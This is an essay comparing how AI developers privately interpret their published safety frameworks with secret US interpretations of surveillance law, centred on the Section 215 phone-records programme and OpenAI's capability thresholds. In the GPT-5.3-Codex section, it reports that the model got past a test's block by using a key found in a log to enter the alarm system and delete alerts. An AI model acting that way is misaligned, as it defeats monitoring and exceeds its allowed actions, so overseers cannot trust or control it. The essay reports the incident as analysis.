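# Private readings of AI safety commitments compared with secret readings of surveillance law

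## What is being compared, and why would anyone compare it?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and the precautions it will take when a model has them. The developer also decides what the framework requires each time it finishes a model. Outsiders can read the framework and later see the model on sale, but they see varying amounts of the reasoning that connects the two.

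US surveillance law has worked in a similar way for much longer. Congress publishes a statute, a court that sits mostly in secret or Justice Department lawyers decide what it allows, and officials act on that decision. In the best-known case, a statute let the government demand business records "relevant" to an investigation, and the court read it so broadly that it covered nearly everyone's telephone records. The public found out seven years later. People who rely on a developer's published promises have reason to ask whether something similar could happen to those promises. They have had more reason since January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, because compliance depends on what the words mean.

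### Statutes, interpretations and orders

A statute is a text that a legislature passes and publishes, usually in general terms because it has to cover cases nobody has met yet. An interpretation settles what those terms mean for a kind of case, and an operational order tells particular people to do a particular thing. US law, for example, forbids torture. After the attacks of September 2001, government lawyers wrote memoranda interpreting this law as not prohibiting interrogators from waterboarding prisoners. An instruction to waterboard one named prisoner would be an order. The order would end with that interrogation, but the interpretation would still apply to later prisoners. In *The New Era of Secret Law*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Elizabeth Goitein (2016) gives this lasting effect as one reason to worry more about ill-considered secret rules than about ill-considered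 secret operations, which may end within days.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISC, is a federal court that rules on the US government's requests for intelligence surveillance. Before 2001 it decided individual applications. Afterwards it also began to issue opinions that set the legal terms for whole programmes of surveillance, and it kept almost all of those opinions secret. In an ordinary court, two sides argue and the loser can appeal. When Goitein wrote, the FISC had heard from anyone other than the government only a handful of times in nearly forty years. The government won nearly every case, and when it won, the case ended there. Companies could contest an order to hand over data, but she found only one known challenge before 2013. Since 2015 the court has been able to ask a panel of independent lawyers for another view, but it can decide not to in any given case.

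The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is the part of the Justice Department that tells the rest of the executive branch what the law permits. Its opinions bind the agencies that receive them, even though it is not a court. Government records that Goitein obtained show that at least a fifth of the opinions OLC issued between 1998 and 2013 were classified. Congress can in principle override a mistaken opinion by passing a clearer statute, but it cannot correct an opinion it has never seen. The torture memoranda came from OLC and were corrected from inside the office. Jack Goldsmith, who took over OLC in 2003, thought them so badly reasoned that he withdrew them, which no head of the office had done before.

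Legal scholars call opinions like these secret law. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, defined the term in "Coming to Terms with Secret Law" (2015) as "legal authorities that require compliance that are classified or otherwise unpublished", as quoted in Just Security's *Secret Law, Targeting, and the Problem of Standards*. Goitein counts a government pronouncement as law if officials treat it as binding and it sets a standard for future conduct, whatever form it takes. She counts it as secret if the government withholds it from the public, even when some members of Congress have read it, because legislators have little to gain from a fight that their voters cannot watch. By the same standard, a developer that explained its reading only to a regulator would still be keeping it secret.

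Secret law includes hidden rules as well as hidden interpretations. In *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government*, a short summary of the same research, Rudesill counted 94 classified addenda to which Congress appears to have given legal force over 36 years. AI developers publish their frameworks, so the closer comparison is a secret reading of a public text. Such a reading is arguably more misleading than a rule that people know is secret, because people who have read the public text believe they know the rule. Goitein writes of the torture memoranda and the telephone-records opinions that "the law on the books misled the public, rather than enlightening it".

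Defenders of secrecy sometimes argue that only officials need to know a rule that is addressed only to them. Goitein replies that a limit on surveillance is also someone's right to privacy, so the people under surveillance have a stake in where the limit falls. Her reply applies fairly well to AI. A developer's rule about models that can hack into hospitals binds only the developer's staff, but hospitals presumably also want to know what the rule means.

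A framework is not law in Goitein's sense, since no government issued it, and both scholars wrote years before the first framework appeared. The comparison uses only a pattern from their work: a public text, an authoritative reading that outsiders cannot see, and conduct that follows that reading.

### What a safety framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first company tried one out that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. By December 2025 twelve had done so, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks differ a good deal. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the company would halt development of a model. The *International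 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their core as "if-then commitments", meaning that the developer must respond in a stated way if a model reaches a stated level of ability.

In practice, this is a series of steps from a threat to a decision about release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas, of which cybersecurity is the easiest to follow.

The threat is that an AI model could let people break into computer systems that are now well defended. The developer uses this threat to define a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires extra protections. OpenAI uses two thresholds, "High" for a model that could make existing dangers significantly worse and "Critical" for one that could create an unprecedented kind of danger. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security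 flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Next the developer tests the model. Developers can't let a model attack real banks, so they use proxy evaluations, such as an attack on a simulated company network, to stand in for a capability they cannot measure directly. If the results put the model over a threshold, a safeguard requirement applies, meaning that certain protections must be in place. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safeguards for a High model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. A Critical model also requires such safeguards during development.

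The release decision comes last. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The developer publishes a system card with the model, a report of the test results and safety decisions.

OpenAI's model Astra went through the last links of this chain in the late summer of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI said that the model, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. After more tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September, that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. It released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against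 harmful hacking. Under the framework, it was up to OpenAI to judge which systems count as "well-protected", how many are "many", and whether the new protections had reduced the risk "sufficiently".

### Amending, rereading and breaking a commitment

People who accuse a developer of going back on its framework often conflate three different acts. To separate them, suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, publishes this commitment: "We will not release a model that can substantially help an attacker disable a power grid until outside experts have tested its safeguards."

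Larkfield amends the commitment if it publishes a new version, with the change marked and dated, that requires tests by "qualified experts" instead of "outside experts". It can then release a model that only its own staff have tested. Critics may think the new text is worse, but they can read it and object before the model is released. OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework is an example of amendment.

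Now suppose that Larkfield does not change the sentence. Its managers decide in a meeting that "release" means an offer to the general public, and the company sells the untested model to 4,000 business customers. This is a private reinterpretation because Larkfield has applied a published commitment in a sense outsiders would not expect, without first changing the text or announcing the reading.

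Larkfield breaks the commitment if its managers agree that the model can help an attacker and that selling it to businesses is a release, but sell it untested anyway because a rival launched a product that week. In that case, nobody in the company reads the commitment as allowing the sale.

The second and third cases look the same to an outsider, who sees only a model on sale that no outside expert has tested. They differ only in the company's internal reasoning, and a company accused of breach has an obvious motive to decide afterwards that it had always understood the words differently. Goitein expects much the same of governments, arguing that where a secret programme contradicts published law, a secret opinion probably makes it lawful. In one area of US practice the categories cannot be separated at all, because a president can modify a published executive order simply by departing from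 it, without telling anyone, so an apparent breach counts as an amendment.

The dates also matter. If Larkfield sells the model in March and changes the text in April, the amendment doesn't settle whether the sale was a rereading or a breach.

An unexpected reading of a rule can be correct as a matter of language. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that would enter an orbital path but come down on its target before completing a circuit. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article on how legal rules fail to keep up with technology, explains that the missile did not violate the treaty because an object is not in orbit until it has gone round at least once. Exploiting this wording let the Soviet Union get around American early-warning systems. In 1979 it openly agreed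 to change the rules, accepting a better-drafted ban that mentioned such missiles by name.

For the same reason, calling something a private reinterpretation does not settle whether the developer misread its own text. The definition depends on what outsiders would expect. This is close to the standard Rudesill proposes for governments, that a secret opinion should always give way to the public law as the public understands it. Outsiders may disagree about what they expected, and a commitment can be so vague that they had no definite expectation. A reinterpretation can also be stricter than the text suggests. For example, Larkfield's managers might quietly decide that "release" includes use by their own engineers, and few people would object.

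### Five claims to test

The comparison is useful only if evidence could count against it. It consists of five claims, and later evidence may support some but not others. For instance, a developer could word its commitments very loosely and still publish every reading of them.

1. The words are elastic. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans "vehicles" from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a toy car is open to argument, and, as *The governance misspecification problem* adds, new technology keeps producing new candidates, such as drones. A speed limit of 55 leaves much less room than an instruction to drive safely. The test for a safety framework is whether two informed people could apply its words to the same model, with the same test results, and reach opposite answers. Elastic wording is no sign of bad faith, since drafters often cannot foresee what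 they are regulating.

2. The interested party interprets them. Here the evidence has to show who has the last word on a disputed term and what that person or company stands to gain. The claim fits OLC, which advises the branch of government it belongs to, better than it fits the FISC, whose judges do not work for the intelligence agencies. A developer that wants to sell a model and also decides whether the model is safe to sell looks, on its face, like a more interested interpreter than either.

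3. Outsiders do not see the reading. Developers publish far more than intelligence agencies do, and OpenAI has committed itself to publishing findings under its framework with each frontier model. But a test score is not an interpretation. A system card can report that a model succeeded in 60 per cent of simulated attacks without explaining why the company thinks 60 per cent falls short of the threshold. The claim fails wherever a developer publishes that explanation before it acts.

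4. No one argues the other side. Before 2015 this was close to a plain description of the FISC. All twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain some provision for oversight, internal or external. An overseer who checks that staff followed the procedure is doing a different job, however, from an opponent who argues that the words require more than the company thinks. The evidence to look for is a person with access to the test results whose task is to press the stricter reading.

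5. The practice drifts in the direction the interpreter wants. This is the hardest claim to establish, because one generous reading may simply be the right one. It takes a series of readings, each looser than the last, or a run of close calls that nearly all go the company's way. The FISC's record of ruling for the government looks like such a run, although government lawyers who brought only strong requests would also have won nearly every time. Readings that cost the interpreter something count against the claim, and OpenAI's decision to place Astra at its own highest level, with the extra safeguards which that level requires, is at first sight one of them.

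## How did the word "relevant" come to cover nearly everyone's phone records?

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic eavesdropping service, to collect telephone records in bulk. The records give the two numbers, the date and time, and the length of each call, but not what anyone said. Officials call this kind of information metadata. For more than four years the NSA collected it on the president's authority alone, without a court order.

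In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed a related programme, in which the NSA intercepted international calls and emails. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, reconstructed what followed after the phone records programme became public. According to its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the *Times* story worried the telephone companies that were handing over records, and by early 2006 reporters at *USA Today* were looking into the records as well. Government lawyers therefore looked for a law under which a court could order the companies to do what they were already doing, and chose Section 215. The lawyers started with a programme and needed a reading of the statute that would fit it.

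### The test Congress wrote

In 1998 Congress let the FBI ask the FISC for records from four kinds of business, including telephone companies and car-rental firms. The FBI needed specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in 2001, extended this power to "any tangible things" from any business. The FBI then had to state only that it wanted them for an authorised investigation.

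In March 2006 Congress added the word "relevant" to the provision as a restriction, two months before the government relied on it to collect nearly everyone's phone records. The FBI now had to give facts showing "reasonable grounds to believe" that the things it sought were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Threat assessments, the FBI's term for preliminary inquiries that need no particular factual basis, did not qualify. The FBI could also obtain only things that were available through a grand jury subpoena or another court order.

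Congress did not define "relevant," but lawyers had been using the word for decades in disputes over subpoenas and similar demands for documents. In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand material that bears on the dispute or could reasonably lead to something that does. A grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, can demand more. A court will reject its subpoena as irrelevant only if there is "no reasonable possibility" that the category of material will help the investigation. Government agencies have similar latitude when they investigate. These demands bring in a lot of useless documents, since nobody can know what is in a file before reading it.

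The broadest grand jury subpoena that the government later cited came from Kansas City. Investigators had heard that drug dealers were wiring money through Western Union, and police searching drug houses had found forms for transfers sent from one office, at the Royalle Inn. The grand jury demanded the records of every transfer above $1,000 from that office over a limited period. An appeals court allowed this, even though many of the customers were presumably innocent. But the judges were uneasy and suggested that the trial court look for ways to narrow the demand, such as limiting it to transfers involving particular suspects or places known for drug trafficking.

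### From one office to every call

The U.S. government first published its case for collecting all call records in August 2013, in a white paper titled *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013). Two months earlier, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked documents about the programme.

The argument starts from the fact that terrorists use telephones. The nation's call records therefore probably include calls between known suspects and unidentified accomplices. Analysts look for these by contact chaining, which means finding every number that has been in touch with a suspect's number, then doing the same for each of those. They can't know in advance where the chain will lead, and it may pass from one telephone company to another or go back several years, so the search works only on a very large set of records. The lawyers concluded that the whole set is relevant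 because analysts can find the few records that matter only by searching all of it.

The lawyers had some support in earlier cases. One court had let the government demand 15,000 patient files from a doctor it suspected of health-care fraud. Another had let the US financial regulator see a law firm's account records for all its clients, because it could not trace transfers of money without them. The second case is closer to the collection of phone records, because investigators also wanted all the records to find hidden connections between a few people. The lawyers also argued that Congress wanted a more flexible standard here, because investigators were trying to prevent attacks by people they could not yet name. Congress had rejected proposals to limit Section 215 to records linked to a suspect. A judge also had to approve every order beforehand, which is not required for a grand jury subpoena.

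The lawyers conceded in the same white paper that none of the cases they cited involved collection on anything like this scale. They also wrote that the cases did not show that courts would routinely permit it in an ordinary investigation.

The Board thought the argument was circular. It made all the records relevant because the government had built a tool that needed all of them. By that reasoning, a tool for searching every bank transaction, hotel booking and library loan would make those records relevant too, and the only limit would be how much data the government's computers could handle. The Board also reviewed the cases the government cited and found that in each one, some fact about the particular investigation had narrowed the demand for records. Section 215 seemed to require a link to a particular investigation too, since it refers to "an" investigation. But in its applications,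 the government listed several terrorist organisations and declared all the records relevant to all of the investigations.

The lawyers addressed the worry about bank records and library loans in the white paper. They wrote that telephone records connect people to one another, whereas one patient's medical file does not lead to another's. This difference is real, though Section 215 does not mention it. It would protect medical files but would be less help with emails or money transfers, which also connect people.

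The word "relevant" was clearly elastic in the way that matters for the comparison with AI developers, because informed lawyers applied it to the same records and searches and reached opposite conclusions. The government took it to mean that the records might help, and the Board took it to mean that a particular fact connected them to a case. People use the word both ways in ordinary speech.

### An order without an opinion

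The FISC had already approved a similar program, the bulk collection of internet metadata such as the addresses on emails. Bush had stopped that collection in March 2004 after a review by OLC. The government then asked the court to authorise it under a different surveillance provision, and in July Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly agreed. She accepted that the whole collection could be relevant even though only a very small part of it related to terrorism. The collection covered only certain communications channels, which were relatively likely to carry messages of interest, and analysts could trace contacts up to two steps from a suspect.

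When the government asked for telephone records in May 2006, its lawyers relied heavily on her decision, but they now wanted records of nearly all the calls the companies handled, and to follow contacts for three steps instead of two. They justified the extra step by pointing out that telephones, unlike email accounts, do not send spam to large numbers of people at once. They did not discuss whether the comparison still held for a collection no longer limited to the more likely channels. The court had accepted a broad reading for one programme, and the government used it as the starting point for a broader one, which looks like the drift described in the fifth claim about private readings.

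The Board found other gaps in the government's legal memorandum. Section 215 refers to records that the FBI obtains, but these records were going to the NSA. The companies would also have to hand over new records every day for ninety days, although nothing in Section 215 clearly allowed the court to order records that did not yet exist. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act also forbids telephone companies to share customer records with the government except in listed circumstances, which do not include a Section 215 order. The government did not tell the court about this last problem until late 2008.

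Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application on 24 May 2006, the day after the date on the memorandum. Most of his ten-page order set rules for handling the records. For instance, analysts could search only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to suspect of a link with terrorism, and the NSA had to destroy the records after five years. The order stated that the application met the statute's requirements, but Howard did not write an opinion explaining why.

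Someone arguing against the government would presumably have raised each of these points at the first hearing. The court's own legal staff checked applications for flaws, but it was not their job to oppose the government. Former FISC judges told the Board that they had been comfortable hearing only from the government about individual suspects, but that opposing views would have greatly improved their decisions on new programmes. The telephone companies could consult lawyers, but the orders forbade them to tell the public. By August 2013 fourteen judges had renewed the programme thirty-four times.

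The NSA, meanwhile, was interpreting the court's orders in its own way. It kept an "alert list" of telephone numbers and automatically compared call records with the list as they came in. In January 2009 the list held nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had passed the test of reasonable suspicion. The court's rules applied to "archived" data, and the NSA said it had believed that they did not cover records not yet archived.

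Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity", because it would make the suspicion test "merely optional". He let the collection continue, but for about six months the NSA needed the court's permission for each number it wanted to search. The Board saw no evidence of bad faith. The NSA's director told the court that the staff who reviewed the agency's reports had never fully understood what one another meant by the terms in them. If so, the NSA undid the programme's main safeguard by reading one technical word narrowly, apparently without anyone intending to.

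Judge Claire Eagan gave the first judicial explanation of the telephone programme on 29 August 2013, after the leak. The FISC's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013) records that she heard Justice Department lawyers and took sworn testimony from FBI and NSA staff. The government told her that its updated legal analysis was not yet ready to present. Eagan accepted that all the records were relevant because the NSA needed all of them to find the terrorists' calls.

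After seven years of collection, the court and the government agreed on the result but read "relevant" differently. Eagan gave the word its ordinary meaning. In the white paper, published three weeks earlier, the government's lawyers had argued that it had acquired a special legal meaning from the subpoena cases.

### What a search could reach

Defenders of the programme stressed that nobody looked at most of the records. An analyst could start a search only from an approved number, or "seed", and in 2012 the NSA used fewer than 300 seeds. According to the white paper, analysts were allowed to see only a tiny fraction of what the NSA stored.

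The Board worked out what one seed could open up. Suppose that each telephone number is in contact with 75 others, and that none of them overlap:

- The first step gives 75 numbers.
- The second gives 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers.
- The third gives 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers.

The analyst would see the complete calling records of the 5,625 numbers in the second step, and the 421,875 numbers in the third would appear in those records. With around 300 seeds, the same arithmetic gives over 120 million numbers. This figure is an illustration, and the true total would have been smaller because real contacts overlap a good deal. Friends and colleagues call the same people, and many people in a town may call the same pizzeria. Still, the third step took the programme far beyond the few hundred people that 300 seeds might suggest.

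From late 2012 the court also let the NSA run these searches automatically and keep the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". The suspicion test limited which records entered the store, but analysts could then search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, using numbers that were not under suspicion.

The government's argument depended on the collection being necessary, so it was fair to ask how useful it was. The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might well have found him anyway. The programme sometimes helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection. It also supplied extra leads about people investigators already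 knew about, but most of its leads duplicated the FBI's own work.

These findings count against the claim that the collection was necessary, which the FISC had accepted from the agencies that wanted the records. They do not settle whether the records were legally relevant, because investigators often demand relevant records that turn out to be useless.

The Board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the legal conclusion and wrote separate statements.

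### What Congress had agreed to

In the white paper, the government's lawyers also argued that Congress had ratified the FISC's reading of "relevant" by extending Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, while the collection was going on. This argument could save the programme even if the reading was doubtful, because when Congress renews a statute without changing it, courts presume that it knows how judges and officials have interpreted the text and accepts their interpretation. How convincing the argument is depends on what members of Congress could find out before they voted.

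By December 2008 the four intelligence and judiciary committees had the government's first application and Howard's order, and officials briefed them many times. Other members of Congress could not read either document. The government prepared a five-page paper for them in 2009, and both intelligence committees made it available before the first vote. Members had to read it in a secure room and leave any notes behind.

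The paper disclosed that the orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies", including calls within the United States. But it contained no legal analysis of how this fitted the word "relevant", and it did not mention that a single search could open the records of thousands of people. Before the second vote, the Senate committee offered an updated version to all senators, but the House committee did not offer it to all representatives. As a result, representatives first elected in November 2010 had no chance to read it.

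Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, knew about the programme but could not describe it in public. In 2010 he told the Senate that "relevant" was "an incredibly broad standard" that could let the government collect information about large numbers of law-abiding Americans. He urged his colleagues to read the paper. The government's lawyers later quoted this warning in the white paper as evidence that members of Congress had understood how broad the standard was.

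In May 2011, during the debate on the second extension, Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat on the same committee, said people would be alarmed if they knew how officials were carrying out the law. Neither senator could say what the interpretation was, so listeners could not check the senators' claims or the government's.

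The Board rejected the claim that Congress had ratified this interpretation. When Congress voted, the FISC had not written an opinion on the telephone programme, so members had no judicial reasoning to adopt. Most of them could not read the order, and those who read the briefing paper had to judge it without help from their own staff or outside experts. Congress had also only postponed Section 215's expiry, which is not quite the same as passing it again. Finally, the Board objected that voters cannot hold their representatives responsible for accepting an interpretation that voters are not allowed to see.

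Harry Reid, then the Senate majority leader, said that members who complained had been given "every opportunity to be aware of these programs". That is a reasonable reply to senators but a poor one to representatives in 2011, and it doesn't apply to the public.

*On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014), a law article, reports that the news media had covered the bulk collection of telephone records before 2013 and that people had sued over it. The government had kept the legal reading more secret than the collection. A newspaper reader in 2010 could have suspected that the NSA had the records, but would not have known that a court had found all of them "relevant" under Section 215.

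### Two judgments on the same argument

Snowden leaked a FISC order that required the telephone company Verizon to provide daily records of all communications to, from or within the United States (Landau and Lubin, 2020). The *Guardian* reported on the order on 5 June 2013. Six days later the ACLU, a civil liberties group, filed a lawsuit, so the government now had to defend its reading against an opponent.

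The government's reading initially prevailed in court. In December 2013 Judge William Pauley, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled that the records as a whole were relevant because having all of them made the NSA's searches comprehensive. He accepted that Congress had ratified this reading. He also thought it would be absurd for the FBI to be able to obtain telephone records with a national security letter, which it issues without asking a judge, but not with a court order under Section 215. The Board answered that this need not be absurd, because Congress might have expected the letters to go on covering telephone records and Section 215 to cover other kinds.

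Pauley heard lawyers argue both sides in open court, and he adopted much the same reasoning as Eagan. This suggests that secrecy and one-sided hearings don't fully explain the broad reading. An open hearing does not guarantee a narrow reading of a word as elastic as "relevant", though this time the losing side could appeal.

In May 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, decided that the programme exceeded what Congress had authorised. It did not rule on whether the programme was constitutional, according to Justia's summary of *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). In a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel from the court's opinion, *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, Judge Lynch (2015) wrote that the FISC's orders differed from subpoenas in quality as well as quantity. Warrants and subpoenas usually seek the records of particular people or companies over particular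 periods, and the FISC's orders had no such limits. The court also refused to treat the two extensions as ratification, because the public and many members of Congress had not known about the programme.

More judges sided with the government than against it, including Pauley and fourteen FISC judges, but the FISC judges had heard only from the government. Once an opponent could challenge the reading in court, it lasted less than two years. In 2020 a second appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, also concluded that the collection had been unlawful.

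The Second Circuit declined to order the NSA to stop so close to 1 June 2015, when Section 215 was due to expire, as the law firm ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority* explains. Judge Sack pointed out in a separate opinion in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al* that Congress could in effect overrule the decision, because it interpreted a statute and not the Constitution. Congress could do so by voting publicly to authorize bulk collection.

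Section 215 briefly expired, and on 2 June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection after a transition of about six months. After that, the telephone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a specific term, such as a person's phone number. The Act also required the government to publish significant FISC interpretations in some form.

Congress still did not define "relevant". According to emptywheel, the Act left the word in the statute, possibly with the FISC's meaning, and put limits around it. The blog's author doubted that these limits would achieve everything the appeals judges had wanted. They are at least easier to apply than the word, because a judge can see whether an application names a telephone number without deciding how much of the nation's calling is relevant to an investigation.

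## How elastic is the wording of AI safety frameworks?

Some terms in AI safety frameworks are easy to check, like a telephone number in a request for records, but many more are open to argument, like "relevant". OpenAI's documents are a good example of both because the company publishes a detailed framework and explains in its system cards how it applied the wording to particular models.

OpenAI has two frameworks. It classified Astra under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, but its designated framework under SB 53 is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on AI. The two overlap but sometimes use the same words in different senses. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In the Frontier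 Governance Framework, it includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

### Four kinds of elastic words

Some of a framework's wording determines which models it covers. OpenAI's commitment to apply its Preparedness Framework to every frontier model it plans to release externally is fairly firm. The framework also covers AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they represent a "substantial increase in the capability frontier", and updates to older models that bring "unexpectedly significant" gains. In general, it applies when a deployment has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. This is slightly circular, because the company has to estimate how dangerous a model might be before it knows whether it must test how dangerous the model is. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

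Threshold words describe the dangerous ability itself. OpenAI rates a model High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what people could get without the model, which OpenAI measures against the tools available in 2021. But "meaningful" is imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's comparison of version 2 with the version it replaced, points out that the threshold could refer to 0.01 per cent of novices or to all of them. Among a million people with some technical background, that could mean 100 people able to make a weapon, or a million.

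Some thresholds leave much less room for interpretation. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for AI self-improvement if, for several months, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. People could argue about what counts as a generation, but OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example.

Sufficiency words determine how good the protections have to be. The main one is "sufficiently minimize", and OpenAI said version 2 set stronger requirements for what that means in practice. Most of these requirements are procedural. Staff must list the ways severe harm could occur, match safeguards to each, choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness, and set a level it has to reach. They then write a report that includes an assessment of the remaining risk.

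OpenAI does not state how much remaining risk is too much. Suppose its staff estimate that, with safeguards in place, a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone to kill 5,000 people, an average of five deaths a year. One reader might accept this for a model that also helps hospitals to defend their networks, another might find it outrageous, and neither would have misread the framework. The critic calls the standard "super vague" and objects that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right answer at any level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had the same difficulty, as it promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

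Trigger words determine when the company has to act. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will work with outside testers "if we deem that a deployment warrants" deeper tests, and then only "when available and feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to consult independent experts. Even the framework's bluntest trigger, an instruction to "halt further development" at the Critical level, needed interpreting once a model reached that level.

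One of the triggers does require a public announcement. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but it must first "rigorously confirm" the facts and judge that the change would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Outsiders may never agree on what counts as rigorous, but they can check whether OpenAI announced the change.

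### How a model came to count as "High"

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It writes software and can carry out long computing tasks largely on its own. A model is High in this area if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of security flaws that would matter in a real attack.

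Nobody can directly test whether a model removes bottlenecks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company turned that phrase into something it could measure. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It then used one proxy evaluation for each skill.

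| Proxy evaluation | What it measures | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag (professional level) | Finding and exploiting flaws | No material difference | No material difference | Isolated puzzles with scripted solutions |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 87% | 90% | Only web applications |
| Cyber Range | Whole attacks on a simulated network | 53% | 80% | Weaker defences than a hardened target |

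The newer model solved 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, and the older one solved eight. A scenario counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so the score reflects the model's best attempt. CVE-Bench measures how often a model succeeds. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges three times each, or about 100 attempts, so the gap between 87 and 90 per cent is roughly three attempts.

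That small gap may have affected the classification, because OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High for not being consistent enough, and CVE-Bench measures consistency. If this test was decisive, the classification depended on a handful of attempts. The company's written account gives both scores but not the pass mark.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three evaluations. OpenAI regards strong results on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because a model that can break into a quiet simulated network might get caught immediately in a real, monitored one. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold, but it treated the model as High because it could not rule out the possibility.

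The wording would also have allowed a company that wanted to avoid a High classification to place GPT-5.3-Codex below that level. "Reasonably hardened targets" presumably have defences, and the model failed the hardest scenarios that involved evading them. It also solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attacks from Irregular, an outside security lab. In Irregular's other tests, it scored 86 per cent on simulated network attacks, compared with 68 for GPT-5.2-Codex, but 72 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 75.

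OpenAI instead interpreted the loose wording cautiously, to its own disadvantage. For instance, it had to monitor conversations for signs of hacking and require people who often used the riskiest functions to verify their identity. This is evidence against the claim that interpreters drift toward the readings they want. The evidence would be stronger if the High level had stopped the release, but OpenAI could still launch the model with these safeguards, and critics disputed whether it had applied all the safeguards that the level requires.

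OpenAI also had to decide what counted as success within each test. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the exercise barred it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI described this as realistic but unintended, closed the gap, and recorded a fail when the model could not find another way to finish. A company that lost its data this way would probably consider the attack successful, and counting it would have raised the model's score to 13 out of 15.

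OpenAI continued to assume the worst in doubtful cases after this model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it tightened its security before it had a firm answer. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the practice only in the past tense, as something OpenAI has done "out of an abundance of caution", and does not promise to repeat it for the next model. OpenAI could therefore drop the practice without changing the framework's wording, although outsiders now have good reason to expect it.

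### Are these words as loose as "relevant"?

A broad reading of "relevant" gave the government more power, whereas a broad reading of a capability threshold gives a developer more duties, because it has to provide more safeguards as it counts more models as High. A developer that wants fewer duties will therefore read threshold words narrowly. It might insist that a model has not "automated" an attack if a person occasionally has to step in. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises this worry, since AI could make human hackers far more effective well before it replaces them. "Sufficiently minimize" is closer to "relevant", because a generous reading lets the developer release more.

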